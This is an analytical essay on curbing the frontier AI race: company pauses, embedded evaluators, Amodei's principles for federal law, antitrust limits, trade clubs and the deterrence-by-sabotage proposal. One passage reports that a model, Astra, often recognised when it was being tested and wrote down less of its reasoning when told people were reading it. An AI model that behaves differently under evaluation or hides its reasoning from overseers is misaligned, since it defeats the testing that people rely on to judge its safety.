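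More than two months after the signing, the companies had agreed mainly on a timetable. The dates still improve on the original text, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important. The blogger Zvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, including through third parties, but he finds no consequence when a test goes badly.

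### Companies that held back alone

Some companies have done more on their own than any shared promise required. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez calls this admirable and expensive, but finds what happened next less reassuring. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

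The company was more cautious with the next version. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI gave up a product close to release, though no agreement obliged it to. This counts against the strong thesis from the first section, since a purely self-interested company would seem to have had good reason to go ahead. However, a model that hacked its customers' systems would have been bad for business, so self-interest may explain part of the decision.

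Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also put off the general release of some advanced models until it was better at detecting misuse.

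These measures could make the postponement more than a delay, but Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the company had postponed anything. Nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the training start, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

The blog also supplies some of the best evidence that the delay was real. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so the blog's author accepts that something was postponed. But he notes that the prospectus described the delay as a commercial risk, while Amodei presented it as an example of responsibility five weeks later, when the shares were already trading.

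Anthropic continued to sell new products during the delay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the company went public. Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, and the shares rose about 7% that day, though an index change that forced some funds to buy may explain much of the rise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly". Any cost will come mostly later, if Anthropic's next model reaches customers after its competitors' models.

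An earlier delay was probably a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had likely given up a large part of a several-month lead. This delay is a better example of restraint than the six-week delay because the model already existed and the company could have sold it.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* contrasts this delay with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

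The effect of a two-week wait before using a new model depends on how often new models arrive and how much they speed up research. Suppose a company trains a better model every 60 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the one before. Without a wait, the company does the equivalent of 72 days' work at the old model's speed before the next model arrives. With a 14-day wait, it works 14 days at the old speed and 46 at the new one, which is equivalent to about 69 days, or 4% less. A 60-day wait would reduce the total to 60, or 17% less, because the company would always be using the previous model.

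A 14-day wait therefore slows research only slightly. Its main value may be to give people time to study a model before relying on it. The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the wait would otherwise delay the research it is meant to help. But the exemption lets the company decide which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless the software enforces them.

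### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

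These releases show that one company's restraint left the general pace of releases much as it was. As in the five-developer example, Anthropic made one of the systems safer while the others continued as planned. The releases don't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's decision to postpone its training run from November to January. Google must have developed most of the models before November, and even without the delay, Anthropic's run would not have produced a competing product by the time they were released.

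Rodriguez expects that a company pausing alone will fall further behind in the future than it would now. Today, a one-month pause puts a company about a month behind its competitors. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, and did three months' worth in one, the same pause would put the company three months behind, and the gap would widen faster as the rival's AI improved. A company that thinks this point is near has a reason to pause now, while it would lose less ground, but also a reason not to pause at all if it fears falling behind at the critical moment.

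### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator with an employee's access to training schedules, test results and internal discussions could see a delay that outsiders cannot. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. By the end of November, Amodei had written that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

An evaluator with full access could answer most of the questions that Tech Trenches raises. They could confirm that the company had planned to start training in November, see whether it used a new model for ordinary research during the 14 days, and check whether the staff who moved to safety projects were doing safety work. These checks would make a company's promises more believable to rivals, which would matter a great deal in a stag hunt.

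The companies have withheld some of the access they promised, but Zvi doesn't accuse them of bad faith. He thinks that even a company with nothing shameful to hide finds it expensive and annoying to open its secrets to outsiders. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security among states. It is worse when an evaluator might later work for a competitor.

The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. If an evaluator reports that a model is too dangerous, the company can still release it. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers could not say whether it was safe. Responsible Care's record after 2005 suggests that outside checks may change little when nobody has to act on the results.

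### Racing to the top

Amodei believes that voluntary restraint can spread without an agreement. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors copy it because they would otherwise lose employees, customers or public approval. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

He describes how this works in recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators within days of Anthropic fits his account, as does the spread of safety frameworks, which OpenAI and Google published after Anthropic introduced the first in 2023.

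Suppose a practice costs a company 2, and a company without it loses employees worth 3 to competitors that have it. Every company then adopts the practice, and none gains by dropping it. If the practice costs 20, the threat of losing those employees is not enough reason to adopt it. Publishing a framework or admitting an evaluator costs little compared with a leading developer's revenue, while a pause of several months may cost billions. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap practices much more readily than expensive ones, just as treaties without enforcement tend to be shallow.

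Competitors may also copy the appearance of a practice without its substance. Zvi worries that some applicants mention a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. He grants that the effects are usually good. The frameworks published after Seoul scored low, which is a more serious sign of this kind of copying, since a company needed only to have a document to be seen as keeping up.

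Zvi's main objection is that Anthropic is in a capabilities race as well as a race to the top on safety. By building some of the world's most capable models, it pushes its competitors to build theirs faster. He also considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei admits the tension but argues that a leading company has more influence over the others. He concedes, though, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. That concession helps his critics, because it means Anthropic could exert some of its good influence without advancing the frontier.

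Amodei's test is whether Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk from AI. Suppose that without Anthropic there would be five developers, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 41%. Anthropic adds a sixth system but makes all the developers more careful. The total rises to 43% if each system's risk falls to 9%, but drops to 39% if each falls to 8%. Anthropic reduces the danger only if its example brings every developer's risk, including its own, below about 8.4%.

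Nobody can measure these probabilities. The example also leaves out a sixth competitor's effect on how fast the others go, and counting that effect would make the test harder to pass. Nor does it include what Anthropic's research and lobbying might achieve. Amodei thinks his company's record supports the strategy, but he doesn't claim it is enough. In his November essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Zvi quotes with approval.

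## Enforcement by law, market access and threats

Amodei therefore wants Congress to bind every frontier developer by law. An outside enforcer can change what a company gains by defecting. If breaking a rule brings a gain G, and the company has to pay a fine F with probability q, breaking it doesn't pay when

qF > G

### Fines and the value of an early release

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue can release a model two months early by skipping legally required safety work. The early release brings $1 billion in extra profit, which the company keeps even if it is fined. These figures are illustrative.

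| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Fine as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion | 150% |
| California's law of 2025 | $1 million per violation | 0.1% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.1% to 0.3% |

The European fine deters the early release if the company thinks it has more than a 67% chance of paying the maximum. Even a certain fine in California would not deter it unless prosecutors could prove a thousand separate violations. This comparison is slightly unfair to the two American laws because they are mainly meant to make developers more open. They punish a developer for failing to publish its safety plans or report an incident, and a small fine may be enough for that, since publishing costs little.

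Fines also take time to impose. The European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion over its Android system in 2018, three years after opening the case. For a company that discounts future costs at 20% a year, a $1.5 billion fine in three years is equivalent to a fine of about $870 million today, which is less than the gain from the early release.

A regulator that can stop the release can deter the company with a lower chance of catching it. If the regulator catches the company in time, the company loses the gain and also pays the fine, so the condition is the same as for inspections, q > G/(G + F). With an immediate fine of $1.5 billion, the company is deterred if the chance of being caught is above 40%. Stopping a release also prevents harm when the threat fails to deter.

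Courts can make a company pay for the damage it causes, but only up to what it owns. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, at least nine tenths of the loss would fall on other people. Amodei therefore wants safety rules as well as liability, and he doesn't want following the rules to protect a company from being sued.

### Amodei's five principles

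*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles that Amodei proposed for a federal law in November 2026. Most of the details in the table come from Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would do | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require one whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it | Who decides whether an assessment is good enough |
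| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed testers check for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and let regulators block a model | Which results make a risk unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders an employee's access, much as bank supervisors have | How much a company may withhold |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides, before a much more capable model helps to build its successor | Which work counts as safety research and is exempt |
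| Pacing | Let regulators block models above certain capability levels if safety has not improved to match | The levels, for which the essay gives no numbers |

The power to block training and internal use matters most, because a law that covered only releases would let companies keep using dangerous models in their own research.

Thezvi supports the principles but doubts that risk reports would constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from the safety policy it actually follows, and he can't see how to specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

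Enforcement also depends on whether the regulator has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI received twelve models in a year and had enough staff to test only eight on time, developers could release the other four before their tests were finished.

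Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, included some of the missing enforcement powers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it included civil penalties for false statements and the authority to block risky models. It also called for evaluators to be rated and assigned, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic that came to light in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what it writes in its essays.

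Congress has passed none of this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill, which would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

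### Punishing broken promises

Existing law gives the government some power to enforce voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

Snapchat told users that their messages would disappear, although recipients had easy ways to keep them. In 2014 the company settled with the FTC and accepted twenty years of outside monitoring, but paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties once the company breaks an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order.

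The FTC could easily act against a developer that falsely claimed an independent auditor had approved its model. A broken promise to pause is harder to punish. The agency would have to show that customers cared about the promise, and that it was misleading when the company made it or that the company let people go on believing it. This is hard to show when a company openly withdraws a pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026, or when the wording is vague, as in the White House Accord.

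Strict enforcement could also lead companies to promise less, just as penalties can weaken what states promise in a treaty.

### When the law forbids a slowdown

Antitrust law may punish companies for keeping an agreement to slow AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a promise among rivals to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exceptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

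In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. AI companies that agreed to a delay would be holding back a dangerous product rather than equipment that reduces harm, but they could not count on that difference as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

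Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose this threat reduces each developer's payoff from 3 to 2 for as long as both keep an agreement to pace. Under the grim trigger, the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Companies may still slow down independently while watching each other, because American courts generally don't treat parallel conduct alone as an agreement. Developers can therefore follow something like a grim trigger strategy, in which each holds back until another speeds up and then never holds back again, as long as they don't agree to do so. But without an agreement, they lack things that would make this restraint more reliable, such as a clear text and a shared way of checking compliance.

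In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow AI down. They say the deal will slow improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. In one, Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and in another Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

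Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, however, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

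The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was sceptical, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar resistance among lawmakers. The Justice Department was more open to discussion and told the laboratories they could have a meeting. It was reportedly considering new guidance and already has a procedure under which companies can describe a plan and learn whether the department would challenge it.

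Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. The statement could be a template for sharing warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection.

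A law that sets the pace would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than each other. American companies are also allowed to lobby Congress together for such a law, though it might be illegal for them to agree among themselves to slow down.

### Who benefits from the rules

Smaller companies suspect the leaders of wanting rules that keep competitors out. Economists use the term regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that after a freeze, the company with the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere also thinks a privately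 coordinated slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage.

Compliance costs can also favor the leading companies, even without a freeze. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which helps most of them but not those about to reach the frontier. A rule that blocks only models above a capability threshold also favors the leaders less than a general freeze would, since it stops them first and lets the others catch up.

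Others think regulated development is still too dangerous. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which perhaps nobody yet knows how to do for superintelligence. But a ban needs stronger enforcement than regulation does, because a company that broke it while everyone else obeyed would have no competitors.

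### Sanctions only for those who promise

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues look for a way to punish recklessness without discouraging useful risks. In their model, two developers compete for a prize. An unsafe developer works faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster. If we ignore the small profits and costs along the way, two safe developers get 50 each. Two unsafe ones get 0.5 × 1.5 × 50, or 37.5 each, because they reach the prize sooner but lose it half the time. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 75 and the safe one gets almost nothing, so the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

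In the model, the two developers together do better by working safely when the risk of disaster is above 33%, but unsafe work still spreads unless the risk is above 78%. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, so a rule that punishes all unsafe work makes them worse off. A regulator would need to know the true risk to avoid that mistake.

Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise safety, and only those that break a promise are punished. A developer willing to promise works safely if its rival also promises, and otherwise races. Refusing to promise therefore yields a payoff of 37.5 against such a rival, compared with 50 for making a promise and keeping it. Breaking the promise would yield 75 if it went unpunished, so a sanction is needed to deter it. In one version, the other developer punishes the violator, whose speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher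 slows from 1 to 0.7 and remains faster. In another version, an outside institution punishes the violator.

In the simulations, developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Han and colleagues find that when the race is short, voluntary promises backed by sanctions produce good outcomes at every level of risk. In the dilemma zone, these promises also improve safety more than punishment alone does.

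The weakest assumption is that a disaster harms only the reckless developer, which loses its winnings. If a disaster also harms the public, two developers may be better off taking a 30% risk while everyone else is much worse off, and letting developers refuse a promise becomes dangerous. The sanction also works only if someone notices the violation before the race ends.

### A fee for cooperation

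*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes a scheme meant to work without compulsion. An intermediary would help laboratories share computing power, data and research, and would charge a fee for each deal. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others, so it should equal the extra danger the deals create by making AI advance faster. The money would pay for research on keeping AI under control.

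Suppose a deal is worth 100 to two laboratories together. Arranging it directly would cost them 60, while an intermediary charges 40. If they split the gains equally, each laboratory gets 30 through the intermediary, 20 by dealing directly and nothing without a deal, so both prefer to pay the fee. A laboratory that later secretly bypasses the intermediary loses access to future deals.

The fund is meant to close what the paper calls the Suicide Region, in which companies release an AI because they fear being second, even though the risk makes the release worth less than nothing. The region exists when

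(1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S)

where π is the chance that the release is safe, D is the damage from a disaster, I is the cost of development and S is the runner-up's share of the prize. If D is 100, I is 10 and S is 0.2, research has to bring the chance of disaster down to about 3.3% to close the region. The paper proves that this happens in a finite time if deals keep coming. But if the winner takes everything, S is zero and the region stays open as long as any risk remains.

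The proof assumes that the funded research improves safety without making AI much more capable. The paper admits that much safety research also makes AI more capable, and shows that if this effect is too large, arranging more deals won't help.

The voluntary fee also works poorly for the most dangerous deals. If the deal above created 150 of extra danger, the right fee would be 150. Unless the law stopped them, the laboratories would refuse to pay it, deal directly at a cost of 60 and still gain 20 each. The intermediary would also have to estimate the danger correctly, and laboratories that want a lower fee have a strong incentive to dispute its estimate.

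### The same problem among governments

Even if the United States and China could each force all their own companies to pace at no cost, each government would still have to decide whether to pass a law requiring it. If each gained more by letting its companies race while the other country's held back, the two governments would face the same prisoner's dilemma their companies had faced, and no authority could fine either government. A government that passed the law could also repeal it as soon as its companies seemed to be falling behind.

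Fear of foreign rivals therefore limits how strict governments can be, unless something changes the incentives between states. The proposals below are meant to change those incentives through tariffs, market access or the threat of sabotage.

### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (William Nordhaus, 2015) examines a club of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. This goes further than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, which would be hard to measure.

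Nordhaus simulated fifteen regions with tariffs from 0% to 10% and target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to sustain a large, stable club. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough. This is another case of the trade-off between how much an agreement requires and how many parties join it.

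In a simplified example, a country exports $500 billion a year to the club and bears the whole cost of any tariff. A 3% tariff costs it $15 billion a year, so it joins if membership costs $10 billion a year but not if it costs $40 billion. If joining means giving up a lead in AI that the country expects to be worth $200 billion a year, only a tariff above 40% would make it join.

In Nordhaus's model, the threat is believable because small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, by making foreign exporters lower their prices. High tariffs don't, because consumers and companies inside the club pay much more or go without. The model's weakest assumption is that countries outside the club don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but a club formed to restrain the United States or China would punish the countries most able to ignore such a rule.

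### Access to markets

Middle powers such as the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada could instead refuse to let unsafe developers sell to their citizens. Companies tend to follow European rules everywhere because making one product for all markets is cheaper than making several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect".

Suppose a group of middle powers provides 30% of a developer's $50 billion in revenue, and half of that is profit. Losing access would cost the developer $7.5 billion a year, so it would accept a safety rule that cost it $5 billion. But it would reject a rule if it expected that complying would mean losing a race worth $100 billion. The developer would also expect to lose less if its customers had no good substitute and pressed their governments to give in.

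Companies sometimes keep products out of a market for a while instead of complying. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features in the European Union, and Meta withheld some of its Llama models there, both citing European rules. A sales ban also does little about models that companies use only internally, unless market access also depends on how a company conducts its research.

The middle powers lose useful technology when they punish a developer, and they risk losing more if the developer's government takes its side. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. A country that needs American chips for its own data centres may decide that a safety rule is not worth risking its supply.

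*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that middle powers could pressure the superpowers by acting together. A larger group loses less from each act of retaliation. It might also control supplies that the superpowers would find harder to replace than customers, since the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan. But each member would gain by making its own deal with the United States or China, so the group would need a way to punish members that defect.

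### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. They think this threat already exists to some extent, and want states to make it clearer and more stable.

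A state that threatens to attack a rival's AI project has a reason to follow through, because stopping the project would prevent its own defeat. In this respect the threat is more believable than nuclear retaliation was, since a state that had already been destroyed would gain nothing by launching its missiles. Whether a state would attack still depends on the risk of war.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded. Sabotage works 60% of the time, but brings a 10% chance of a war in which the state would lose 400, so the average loss from sabotage is 40. If the project has a 50% chance of success, sabotage prevents an average loss of only 30, and the state waits. It sabotages the project once the chance of success is above 67%. A state building superintelligence could therefore feel safe for most of the project, and might finish before the other state was sure enough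 to act.

Critics doubt that a rival could judge the chance of success so precisely. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may miss real progress or mistake harmless work for a breakthrough. The second error could start a needless war. In the example, a state that believed the chance of success was 90% would attack even if the true chance was 30%.

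The damage may also be temporary. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but not a method that hundreds of researchers remember or a model that its owners have copied to other sites. If the developer needs only six months to recover, the attacker has risked war for a six-month delay and will then have to decide whether to attack again, when the project is better hidden.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The lower death toll makes threats of sabotage more believable. They also recommend agreeing on more transparency about AI projects, which would make mistaken attacks less likely but requires rivals to allow the kind of inspection they have so far refused.
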